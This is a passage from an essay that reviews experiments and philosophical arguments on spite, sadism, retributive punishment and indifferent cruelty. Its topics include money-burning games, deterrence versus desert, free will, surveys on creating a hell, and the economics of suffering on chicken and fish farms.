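Economists have run much larger experiments in which people can destroy each other's earnings. Losing a few pounds is only annoying, so these games are better tests of spite than of sadism.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four and let them earn money by betting. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received gifts, and everybody knew it. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound. Nobody could gain money by doing this, yet 62.5 per cent did it, and players were about as likely to do it at the highest price as at the lowest.

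The choice of victims suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. Most players burned the richest person's money at least as much as anyone else's, and players without gifts burned gifts more than winnings. Some players who had received gifts were also afraid. One wrote on a questionnaire that the others were bound to attack, and added, "So I fried them first".

In *Fear the evil eye*, Zizzo carried out only one player's decisions, chosen at random after everyone had decided, so there was no point in striking first. Almost half the players still burned money, and three in four again cared about rank in the same way. An envious player wants the gap between himself and richer players to close, and might be just as content if someone gave him more money instead.

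In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove envy as well. They paid 40 Dutch students to rate magazine advertisements, with the same expected earnings for everyone. After each round, the students could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's money, without gaining or losing any themselves. They destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner could see who was responsible, and in 39.4 per cent when a random loss helped to hide what they had done. Students who had earned less were no more destructive than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive.

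Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to the pleasure of being nasty, but that phrase covers more than one thing. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these games, propose a formula that makes the difference clear. Slightly simplified, the utility a player gets from destroying someone's money is

*s* + *α* + *βδ* + *r* − *c*

Here *s* is what the player gains by comparing his wealth with the victim's, *α* is the satisfaction of the act itself, *δ* is the amount of damage, *β* is the satisfaction he takes in each unit of damage, *r* is the satisfaction of retaliating for an actual or expected attack, and *c* is the price. He destroys the money if the total is positive.

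Only *β* represents a wish for the other person to lose. A student who destroys money because there is nothing else to do has a positive *α*, and might have been just as happy to press a button that turned on a light. Because destroying money was free and expected earnings were equal, Abbink and Sadrieh's result could come from *α*, *β* or *r*.

Fear, which belongs under *r*, is a very important motive. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one had it. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar drop, from about half to 4 per cent. When they also gave players a way to defend themselves, most of those who had struck first chose defence instead.

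Some players also destroy money in other one-sided games, where fear cannot explain it. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 per cent of players destroyed money although nobody could destroy theirs. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 11 per cent among more than 400 Americans in an online game where destroying money cost nothing. These figures are probably closer to the true frequency of spite than Abbink and Sadrieh's 39.4 per cent.

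Boredom may explain part of even the 11 per cent figure. Players destroyed significantly less when Müller and colleagues gave them something else to do alongside the game. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, concede that in the simplest games people may destroy money just to be "doing something", though they cite an experiment that tried to control for this and still found destruction.

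Two meta-analyses by Karakostas and colleagues cover 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who took about 30 per cent of their opportunities to destroy money. That average includes games of revenge, where the rate was 60 per cent, and games about cooperation, where it was 14 per cent, so it doesn't show that three people in ten are spiteful. The researchers found no sign that journals favour studies with more destruction, so the behaviour itself seems real.

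Revenge also seems to explain part of a stranger result. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 groups around the world. Four players each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing increased the group's total but left the contributor with less. Players could then spend a token to remove three from any other player.

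Students in all 16 groups punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Boston students rarely did. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. In seven of the groups, students clearly did more of it after someone had punished them in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but generous contributors were the most likely suspects. A player who cared about rank also had a motive, since the victim lost three times what the punisher spent. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, so it depends heavily on what people expect of one another.

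Jeon and Mago also suggest that some people simply want to influence what happens to others, for good or ill, and Hobbes might cite this in support of his view. They point to a field experiment in Namibia in which 16 per cent of the people who destroyed a partner's money also gave more than the median to a common fund. But that figure would be closer to half if destructiveness were unrelated to generosity, so most of the destroyers were evidently not looking for just any way to affect others.

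### How people might learn to enjoy it

Most people find it upsetting to hurt someone, at least the first time. Baumeister and Campbell tried to explain how anyone comes to enjoy it, using psychologist Richard Solomon's opponent-process theory. According to this theory, a strong emotion sets off an opposite reaction that brings the body back to normal. The opposite reaction starts later and lasts longer than the original emotion. With repetition, it becomes quicker and stronger, while the original emotion fades.

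Parachuting is a standard example. A beginner is terrified in the air and relieved on the ground. After many jumps, he feels little terror, and the relief has become an exhilaration that can last for hours. A new torturer may similarly feel horror and then relief. By his fiftieth victim, the horror may be slight and the pleasant reaction strong, so that he starts to look for victims, and perhaps for harsher methods, as an addict looks for a larger dose. Baumeister and Campbell thought that guilt keeps most people from reaching this stage.

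Chester's results don't fit this account very well. If the pleasure is a reaction to distress, it should come mainly after the act, but his sadistic participants felt pleasure during it and were sadder and angrier soon afterwards. That looks like the same process with the emotions reversed, so that pleasure comes first and distress is the reaction. Chester compares this to drinking, where the good feeling fades, a hangover follows, and the person may treat the hangover with another drink. On this version of the theory, repetition should make cruelty less enjoyable and harder to give up.

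None of Chester's participants was a professional torturer, though, and an hour in a laboratory can't show what happens over fifty victims. Buckels and colleagues found that students who ground up more bugs reported more pleasure, but this may be because those who enjoyed grinding up the first bug chose to continue.

On either version, someone who foresees the process has a reason not to start, just as she has a reason not to try heroin. For a person who already enjoys cruelty, the answer depends on his motive. If he hurts people only for the feeling, and the feeling is brief and leaves him miserable, he would do well to find another pleasure. But if he wants them to suffer, he may be willing to accept his own misery afterwards.

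### What could make a sadist stop?

Correcting a sadist's false beliefs probably wouldn't do much to reduce his enjoyment of cruelty, because he needs to believe little more than that his victim is in pain. Chester suggests that showing sadists that their victims aren't suffering might discourage them, although he adds that this needs more testing. If the victims are suffering, this would require deceiving the sadist, and a more intelligent sadist would be harder to deceive. New knowledge could even give a sadist new victims. For example, a sadist who thinks that lobsters feel nothing gets no sadistic pleasure from boiling one, but he might if a biologist convinced him that they feel pain.

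Some beliefs about victims do seem to restrain people. According to the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, people are less aggressive towards a stranger if they learn that they share a first name or a birthday, and people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. But a shared birthday is no reason to spare anyone, and a more rational agent might well ignore it. The ability to feel pain is a far more relevant similarity, but the sadist already believes that the victim can feel pain.

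Much of the destruction in the money games depends on another kind of belief, about what the partner will do. In the poorer grazing areas of the Namibian experiment, 93 per cent of people who expected their partner to destroy their money destroyed the partner's, compared with 22 per cent of those who expected no attack. Some destroyers may have expected an attack because they assumed that everyone else was like them. But good evidence that the partner was harmless would probably have stopped many of them, because they were frightened rather than spiteful.

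Choosing better means might do more to reduce cruelty, if a sadist can get what he wants from pretence. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, people with higher sadism scores reported less bad mood than others after playing a violent game, but not after playing a nonviolent one. They reported more good mood than others after both kinds of game. The players knew that nobody was suffering, so some of what everyday sadists enjoy doesn't require a victim. Other people enjoy violent games too, and a review, *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, collects reports of happiness and even euphoria from a wider range of players.

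Someone who wants only the feeling that cruelty gives them, and who understands the risks, should choose a game over risking prison. But a game won't satisfy someone who wants a particular woman to suffer, because it doesn't hurt her. Chester's migraine experiment suggests that some sadistic people care whether the harm is real. The study of games measured players' mood but didn't track whether they became kinder to real people.

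Most human sadists have competing ends, as Street pointed out, and these must fairly often outweigh the mild sadism of psychology students. Cost also matters a little. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, according to Karakostas and colleagues, people destroyed money about six percentage points less often when they had to pay to do it. The coherent Caligula has no such competing ends, but he would still have reason to fear his victims' friends.

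In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, students who could not hide that they were destroying money soon almost stopped. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to fear of retaliation rather than kindness, because students who could hide it carried on. Destruction also jumped in the last round, when there was no later round for retaliation. That jump may be peculiar to one small experiment, since Karakostas and colleagues looked for it in 16 papers and didn't find it. If it is real, the students were reasoning quite well about when they could safely be nasty.

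A sadist who thinks further ahead will be more careful, but not necessarily less cruel. A patient bully, for example, may pick victims nobody believes. Self-control may still reduce cruelty in the moment. *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, an article by Chester for the International Society for Research on Aggression, describes a brain-imaging study in which people retaliated against someone who had provoked them. Those who more strongly inhibited their brain's reward response were less aggressive.

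## Would a more rational agent still want wrongdoers to suffer?

Many people who would never hurt anyone for pleasure still want murderers to suffer. Some of the oldest writing on punishment treats this wish as irrational. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the title character claims that only someone taking mindless revenge, like a wild animal, punishes a man because he did wrong. He argues that because nothing can undo the past, a rational person punishes to stop the offender and anyone who sees the punishment from doing the same thing.

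The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote in *On Anger* that a sensible person punishes to prevent future wrongs, not because a wrong was done, and he credited this claim to Plato. Hobbes made it the seventh of his laws of nature in *Leviathan*. He wrote that anyone who returns evil for evil should consider how much good will follow rather than how great the past evil was. He allowed punishment only to correct the offender or to guide other people. He argued that revenge for any other reason has no purpose, because a purpose always lies in the future ("the end is always somewhat to come"), and that glorying in someone's pain for no purpose is contrary to reason.

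Hobbes's argument doesn't quite work. A woman who wants her brother's murderer to suffer wants something in the future. Only her reason lies in the past, and people often act for such reasons. A man may tend a grave because he promised a dying friend he would, even though nobody else knows about the promise. Hobbes would need to explain why a past promise can give someone a reason to act when a past murder can't.

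### What are punishers trying to achieve?

Protagoras thought that the Athenians already punished people to prevent crime, and many people today give the same reason for punishing. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) cites several studies in which people most often justified the death penalty as a deterrent. But its supporters continued to support it even when researchers gave them compelling evidence that it didn't deter crime.

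Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson tested whether the sentences people choose follow the logic of deterrence. The threat of a penalty *S* deters a calculating criminal only if *p* × *S* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability that the police catch the criminal and *G* is the gain from the crime, measured on the same scale as the penalty. *S* must therefore be greater than *G*/*p*, so if the chance of capture falls from one in two to one in ten, the penalty has to be five times as severe. Someone who wants to deter should also be harsher when newspapers will report the sentence, although neither the chance of capture nor the publicity changes what the criminal deserves.

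In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about a crime and chose a punishment. Those who read about a worse crime, or a criminal with a worse motive, chose an average severity of 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the rest. That is the difference between slightly more than a year in prison and several months. The difficulty of detecting the crime and the publicity it would get made no clear difference to the punishment. A second experiment, with 329 students, compared a man who dumped toxic waste for profit with an embezzler who passed the money to underpaid factory workers, and had the same result.

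The students don't seem to have been trying to deter people when they first sentenced the criminal. When the researchers asked 96 of them to sentence him again according to what he deserved, their sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as their original 3.8. When asked to sentence him purely as a deterrent, they raised the punishment by about a point, whatever the chance of capture, so perhaps they didn't know how to deter people.

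People do care about preventing crime. In a third experiment, students wanted a company to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching the embezzler. They also said they supported both desert and deterrence as reasons to punish. But the sentences they chose depended only on what the embezzler deserved, perhaps because they thought better auditing would prevent more embezzlement than a longer sentence.

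Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, studied which facts people want before they choose a sentence. Jarrett's *An eye for an eye…* (2006) reports that 42 students had five chances to ask for information about a crime. They could ask about desert (the harm done and the criminal's intentions), the risk that he would offend again, or matters relevant to deterrence, such as publicity. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014), 97 per cent asked about desert first, and 64 and 57 per cent asked about it on the next two turns. The first choice is weak evidence of a retributive motive, since someone who wants to prevent crime also needs to know how harmful the crime is. The later choices are better evidence, because the students already knew something about the crime and still wanted to know more about what the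 criminal deserved.

In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. People who wanted to prevent crime might be expected to lock up those offenders for longer too. Support for torture may also be partly retributive, although people usually defend torture as a way to get information. According to an article on Nieman Watchdog, people's support for torturing a suspect depended on what he had done, not on what he might know.

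Philosophical Disquisitions objects that these experiments treat desert and deterrence as rivals, when a person could want to deter crime without giving anyone more than a proportionate sentence. Such a person would refuse to add years to an embezzler's sentence merely because embezzlement is hard to detect. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the students didn't shorten the sentence when detection was easy and a milder one would have been enough. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

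### Punishment that nobody will notice

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) required participants to pay to punish someone, whereas sentencing an imaginary criminal costs nothing. In some cases, they also ensured that the person would never learn of the punishment.

In their experiment, 111 men in Zurich each played 54 games, with different partners every time. The player and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third person, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money, and the trustee could then return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The player could then spend up to five more francs on punishment, and every ten centimes he spent cost the trustee twenty. In some games, the trustee would receive a message about the punishment, but in others would learn nothing of it and couldn't work it out from the final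 payment. The experimenters checked that the players understood this.

The players still paid to punish trustees who returned nothing, even in secret. Some of this could have been envy or spite, so in further games a computer chose how much the trustee returned. The players spent more on secretly punishing trustees who had chosen to keep everything than on secretly punishing those for whom the computer had made that choice. This comparison combines the secrecy and innocence tests. Deterrence, envy and spite can't fully explain the result, so the players do seem to have wanted wrongdoers to be worse off.

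Participants spent even more when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson, or to hurt the trustee's feelings as well.

After the games, the players rated their own motives on a five-point scale. They rated deterrence 3.06 on average and retribution only 1.75. Their ratings for deterrence correlated with how much more they spent when the trustee would find out (0.42), but their ratings for retribution had almost no correlation with how much they spent on retribution (0.02). They may not have recognised their retributive motive, or may have been embarrassed to admit it. If such people were shown that a punishment doesn't deter, they would lose the reason they give for it but might still want to punish.

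### Does revenge bring relief?

Some people take revenge to feel better. In an experiment by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips, angry participants who believed that aggression relieves anger retaliated more harshly than others, but not if they thought they had taken a pill that kept their mood from changing. Other people seem to care less about their mood. According to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, Gollwitzer and Bushman found that participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to make them feel better.

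People who take revenge to feel relief may be making a mistake. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008), students played an investment game in which another player urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped contributing. The player was a computer program, though few students suspected it, and ended up with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Fifteen students could then pay to reduce the player's earnings, and fourteen did.

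On a seven-point scale of mood, these students averaged 3.5, compared with 4.8 for students who never had the chance to punish her. Ten minutes later, they were also thinking about her more. Yet all fifteen believed they would have felt even worse if they hadn't been able to punish her. In a later experiment, students who watched someone else punish her were in about as good a mood as those who saw no punishment.

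These groups were very small, and the comparison doesn't quite match the choice of someone deciding whether to take revenge, because the students who didn't punish the cheat didn't know they could. Someone who knows he could retaliate but holds back might brood even more. The cheat also never responded to her punishment, and later experiments suggest that the wrongdoer's response matters.

In *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler distinguish between an avenger who wants to see the offender suffer, even by bad luck, and one who wants the offender to understand that the suffering is a response to what he did. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt tested both ideas in three experiments in which participants punished someone they believed was another participant. The abstract of their paper, *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, reports only weak support for the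 idea that suffering alone is enough, and much stronger support for the idea that the offender has to understand. According to The Psychologist, the researchers concluded that revenge can satisfy victims only if offenders understand the reason for it.

Victims may also want the offender to change. Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, in *Get the Message*, found that victims were most satisfied when the offender accepted the punishment's message and showed a change of attitude. These victims could also accurately predict their satisfaction when they knew whether the offender would respond. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that a message showing moral change left victims more satisfied and more willing to reconcile than a message that restored their sense of power.

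Some victims, then, may want the offender to suffer partly to make him understand. They would have less reason to want this if an honest conversation or an apology had the same effect. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* argues that these findings challenge the view that people are naturally retributive, because a retributive person should be equally satisfied whatever effect the punishment has on the offender. This conclusion is hasty, because a retributivist may think that a murderer deserves to suffer *for the murder*, and that he hasn't done so if he thinks he has just been unlucky. The players in Zurich also paid for punishments that the trustee could never understand.

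An apology probably isn't enough for the worst crimes. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Gromet and Darley asked people to send offenders to a court that would only repair the harm, one that would only punish, or one that would do both. People accepted the court without punishment for Halloween pranks, but not for attempted rape or murder. In *Punishment and Beyond*, Gromet and Darley found that people considered other goals just as necessary as punishment, so they cared about repairing the harm but didn't think repair made punishment unnecessary.

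### Which mistakes can knowledge correct?

Seneca tells a story about a Roman commander, Gnaeus Piso. A soldier came back from leave without his companion, and Piso, assuming he had murdered the man, sentenced him to death. As the soldier bared his neck for the sword, the companion appeared. The officer in charge stopped the execution and took both men to Piso, who was so angry that he had all three killed: the soldier because he had already been condemned, the companion for causing the condemnation, and the officer for disobeying an order.

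Anyone who wanted only the guilty to suffer would have let the men go. Piso's anger lasted longer than the belief that caused it, and he invented new crimes to justify it. A more rational Piso would have changed his mind when the companion appeared.

Knowledge can also show that a whole class of people is innocent. European courts once executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. A magistrate who wants witches to burn for raising storms will see that nobody is guilty of it once he understands that magic can't affect the weather.

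A punisher can also be mistaken about an offender's mind. Darley and his colleagues asked participants about a man whose violence was caused by a brain tumour. In the other cases participants wanted to give offenders what they deserved, but they wanted to lock this man up to prevent further harm. Better brain scans might reveal more offenders whose violence has a similar cause.

But better knowledge would also expose guilty people who currently escape punishment. A retributive ruler who could solve every crime would punish fewer innocent people and many more guilty ones. If most crimes in her country had previously gone unsolved, she could easily inflict more suffering overall than before.

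None of these discoveries would affect the belief that guilty people deserve to suffer. A detective can prove that a man committed murder, but no evidence about the murder could show whether his suffering would be good. Philosophers who reject this belief have to argue against it in another way, and many begin with free will.

### The argument from free will

In *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen suggested that every criminal resembles the man with the tumour in the way that matters. They imagined scientists who design a man, Mr Puppet, to become a criminal by choosing his genes and controlling his upbringing. He commits a murder. Mr Puppet is sane and acted on his own desires, but it seems unfair to say that he deserves to suffer. Greene and Cohen argued that genes, upbringing and chance shape other criminals just as thoroughly,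 though nobody planned the result. They expected neuroscience to persuade people of this gradually, and thought that punishment should then aim only at future benefits.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom developed a similar argument in four steps. In his first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate the brain of a man called Plum so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his community trains him rigorously to be selfish. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where earlier events settle what he does. Pereboom thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case, and that he doesn't deserve it in the last either, because there is no relevant difference between any case and the next. Plum still wouldn't deserve blame if his decision began with a random event in his brain, because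 he wouldn't control that event.

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso would replace retribution with something like quarantine. A state may isolate someone with a dangerous infection even though he has done nothing to deserve it, provided the state does him no more harm than necessary. They would have the state treat dangerous criminals the same way. This could still mean keeping a murderer locked up for decades, but there would be no reason to make his prison unpleasant.

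Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who imagined the judge and the tropical island, replies that an act isn't excused just because it was caused. If someone pushes a man into a passer-by, the man has an excuse because he didn't choose to hit anyone, not because his movement had a cause. If having a cause were enough to excuse an act, we would have to excuse everything anyone does in a deterministic world, and stop praising people as well.

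As a compatibilist, Moore thinks people can be responsible for acts that earlier events determined. A compatibilist must either find a relevant difference between Pereboom's cases or accept that Plum deserves blame even when neuroscientists manipulate him. Some take the second position, which is consistent but hard to believe.

Even if compatibilists are right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. In a forum discussion, *Crime and punishment*, one commenter defends moral responsibility as essential for deterring people from harming us. Hobbes could have accepted that kind of responsibility without wanting anyone's suffering for its own sake.

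Caruso has another argument for people who are unsure about free will. Punishment does serious harm, so the case for deliberately harming someone should meet a high standard of proof, as a criminal conviction does. Philosophers disagree so deeply about free will that the case for retribution doesn't meet that standard. This seems the best argument for a rational agent who is uncertain, as long as harming someone who doesn't deserve it is worse than sparing someone who does. Most retributivists accept something like that condition when they say it is better to free a guilty person than to hang an innocent one. The argument therefore gives them a reason to be lenient even if they think desert probably exists.

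### Do people punish less if they doubt free will?

Azim Shariff and colleagues tested Greene and Cohen's prediction in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). People who believed more strongly in free will favoured more retribution. In one experiment, students who read a passage rejecting free will recommended roughly half as long a sentence for an imaginary killer as students who read something else. Reading about neuroscience, or taking a university course in it, also seemed to make people less punitive.

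Later studies have mostly failed to support this. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2017) found that changing people's general belief in free will didn't affect their moral judgments, which depended instead on whether they thought the particular offender had been able to choose. Genschow and colleagues (2021) found that German judges who read a text against free will believed in it less afterwards, but didn't recommend milder punishments. In a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, Genschow and colleagues (2023) concluded that such texts slightly weaken belief in free will. After correcting for small samples and unpublished results, they found little evidence of any effect on behaviour or other attitudes.

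Reading a short text is a poor substitute for philosophical reflection, though, so these results don't show how someone would punish after years of being convinced that nobody has free will. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky has been convinced of this for decades, yet he opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about inflicting endless agony on Hitler, as David Althaus and colleagues note in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. He insists that he would never want to act on it. His understanding of human behaviour seems to have changed what he would do without removing the wish to inflict suffering.

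### Does evolution explain the belief away?

Another argument against desert doesn't depend on free will. Vengefulness may have evolved because it deters attacks, and *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), an essay published on the psychologist Michael McCullough's website, also treats deterrence as the purpose of revenge. If so, our ancestors could have acquired the desire to retaliate whether or not anyone ever deserved to suffer. And if we would believe in desert whether or not it existed, our belief is no evidence that it does. Greene similarly argues that philosophical theories of desert rationalise emotions that evolved because they were useful.

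Some experiments fit this explanation and suggest that people who punish are protecting themselves rather than perceiving what others deserve. Crockett's players spent more on secret punishment when the trustee had cheated them than when the trustee had cheated the bystander, though what a thief deserves shouldn't depend on whose money he stole. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who don't know how someone would treat them infer it from how he treats others, and punish him accordingly. When they do know, they punish mainly according to how he treats them.

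A retributivist can accept this and ignore her own anger, much as courts don't let victims choose the sentence. Crockett's players also punished secretly on behalf of the bystander, though the evidence for this is weaker.

A broader reply is that the argument would discredit too many beliefs. Natural selection also helps to explain why parents love their children and why we pity people in pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief in desert, it might equally discredit the belief that other people's suffering is bad, and then there would be little reason to prefer Hobbes's kind of punishment either. Someone could answer that anyone in agony has direct evidence that suffering is bad, while nobody has comparable evidence that a murderer's agony is good. But knowing that my own agony is bad for me doesn't prove that I have a reason to care about anyone else's, so this answer needs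 a premise like Parfit's.

Friedrich Nietzsche made an older argument of this kind, suggesting that the wish to punish comes from resentment and cruelty. In reply, Moore suggests thinking about guilt instead of anger. He discusses Richard Herrin, who killed his girlfriend with a hammer while she slept because she wanted to leave him. Moore hopes that if he had done such a thing, he would feel "guilty unto death" and think he deserved to suffer. This judgment doesn't come from resentment, and he thinks it would be condescending to hold himself to a standard he didn't apply to Herrin.

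This answers Nietzsche well but is less convincing against the evolutionary argument, since guilt may also have evolved because it was useful. Someone who visibly suffers for what he did may regain his neighbours' trust more easily. A guilty person might also want above all to repair the harm, and consider his own suffering useless. Still, neither side has shown that the other has overlooked a fact or contradicted itself. A very intelligent agent might fully understand all these arguments and still believe in desert.

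### Who would create a hell?

How much suffering people think others deserve also matters. Most people who want murderers punished don't want them tortured forever, but a surprising number said they do in a survey by Althaus and colleagues. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of the 1,084 who met their standards for attention and honesty.

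Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The second was that they themselves would create a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, if they could. The third was that the world should have such a system. Participants also answered two questions about how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain and what proportion of humanity deserves to feel it forever.

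The researchers counted participants as consistently endorsing the creation of hell only if they agreed with the first statement, chose "Forever" as the duration and put the proportion at 1 per cent or more. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Results for the other two statements were broadly similar. More than half of all participants thought that at least one person in a hundred deserves unbearable pain forever.

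One objection is that many people who take online surveys don't read the questions. Answers to single questions were certainly unreliable. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks. One reader pointed out that the Chinese participants seemed less careful than the British and American ones, so even the filtered answers might be less reliable in China.

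The researchers replied that someone answering at random was very unlikely to count as consistent, because "Forever" was the last of eleven options. Such a person would meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time, well below the rates they found. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would meet them every time, but the researchers had several ways of catching such people, such as excluding anyone whose estimates of how many people deserve extremely happy lives and how many deserve endless pain added up to more than 110 per cent. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

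So carelessness probably doesn't explain everything, although it may explain much of the difference between countries. It is harder to know what people meant. Althaus and colleagues admit that some may have read the question quickly and just expressed strong disapproval of evil people. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent and so wanted the suffering as a means. Endorsing hell also correlated modestly with sadism (0.25), so some who endorsed it may have used desert as an excuse.

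Few survey participants would act on their answers if they had to build and run a torture chamber themselves. Althaus and colleagues worry that sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on them as easy as answering a survey.

Many of these people might change their minds if they thought about it consistently. Retributivists usually hold that punishment must be proportionate, and endless agony eventually exceeds any finite amount of suffering. Someone who thinks that even the worst crimes do finite harm would therefore have to reject eternal punishment, though he could still support a very long and terrible one. But Thomas Aquinas argued that a sin against an infinite God is in one respect infinite and deserves a punishment that is infinite too. Someone who believes this can consistently want the suffering to continue forever, and pointing out an inconsistency wouldn't sway fanatics who refuse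 to examine their views.

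## Would a more rational agent stop causing suffering it does not care about?

Much of the suffering that people cause is a by-product of pursuing something else, not something they enjoy or think is deserved. A farmer raises fast-growing chickens because they are cheap, and the fast growth damages their legs. He would be just as willing to raise healthy birds if they cost the same.

Intelligence may not remove indifferent cruelty, because an indifferent person has no reason to look for a painless method or to give up anything extra to use one. This kind of cruelty might still seem easier to remove than any other, since he also has no reason to refuse a painless method that works equally well.

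### What a little concern is worth

Suppose a fish farmer can kill his fish in two ways. If he lets them suffocate, each one suffers for ten minutes. If he stuns them first they feel nothing, but he pays *d* cents more per fish. Let *w* be the number of cents he would pay to spare a fish one minute of suffering. He will stun the fish if

10*w* > *d*

A farmer who does not care at all has a *w* of 0. One who cares very slightly might have a *w* of 0.05, so he would pay up to half a cent to spare a fish the whole ten minutes.

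| Extra cost of stunning one fish | No concern | Very small concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | suffocates them | suffocates them |
| 0.4 cents | suffocates them | stuns them |
| Nothing | does either | stuns them |
| Less than nothing | stuns them | stuns them |

When stunning costs a cent per fish, neither the slightly concerned farmer nor the indifferent one does it. If the price falls far enough, the slightly concerned farmer starts stunning his fish, while the indifferent one waits until it costs him nothing.

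If each fish costs the same to stun, the size of the farm doesn't affect either farmer's decision, because the expense and the suffering grow together. Size can matter if the farmer must also buy a stunning machine for $10,000. Suppose the machine costs 0.4 cents per fish to run, and stunning a fish is worth 0.1 cents more than that to the slightly concerned farmer. He will buy the machine if he expects to kill more than ten million fish. The farmer with no concern will never buy it, and to save a dollar he would suffocate ten million fish, which causes about 190 years of suffering.

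Small concern achieves less if it doesn't grow with the number of victims. A farmer who will spend at most $20,000 a year to ease his conscience, however many fish he kills, can pay the running cost of stunning five million. If he starts killing a billion a year, he will let nearly all of them suffocate.

### Cheaper chicken

Better technology can end suffering that people cause but do not care about, without changing their values. Lorries replaced cart horses in cities because lorries were cheaper to run, and drivers stopped whipping horses whether or not they had ever pitied the animals.

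Technology has mostly increased the suffering of chickens. Breeders produced birds that grow much faster and need less feed per kilogram of meat, but have more health problems. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* attributes almost 90 per cent of the increase in growth between the 1950s and 1990s to genetic selection. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens. That was 1.85 per cent more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74 per cent of land livestock, or 23 billion animals at any time, live on factory farms, though the global figure is very uncertain.

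Farmers could switch to slower-growing breeds. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that this would spare each bird at least 33 hours of intense pain for a slightly higher production cost. Sentient Media, covering the same research, gives a range of 15 to 100 hours of suffering for about a dollar more per kilogram. If a bird yields two kilograms of meat, preventing an hour of suffering costs between 2 and 13 cents.

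Many shoppers would probably say that an hour of a chicken's pain matters more than 13 cents. Yet only a fraction of British chicken meets higher welfare standards, partly because of a mismatch between what shoppers buy and what they understand, according to the Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views on improving UK broiler*. Food companies that promised to use slower-growing breeds have struggled to do so, and many cite cost, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence*.

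Concern for animals has improved the lives of some. The European Union, for example, banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. But neither concern nor cheaper substitutes have stopped the number of slaughtered animals from rising. Meat grown from cells could eventually stop the rise if it became cheap and good enough, even if people cared no more about chickens than they do now.

### Choosing not to know

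Some shoppers may care about animals but avoid finding out how they live. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) describes a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma by Lusk, Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood, in which about a third admitted to being wilfully ignorant about pork production. When offered a picture of the housing for pregnant pigs, about a third preferred a blank screen, partly to avoid guilt. An indifferent person might not bother to look at the picture, but would have no reason to avoid it.

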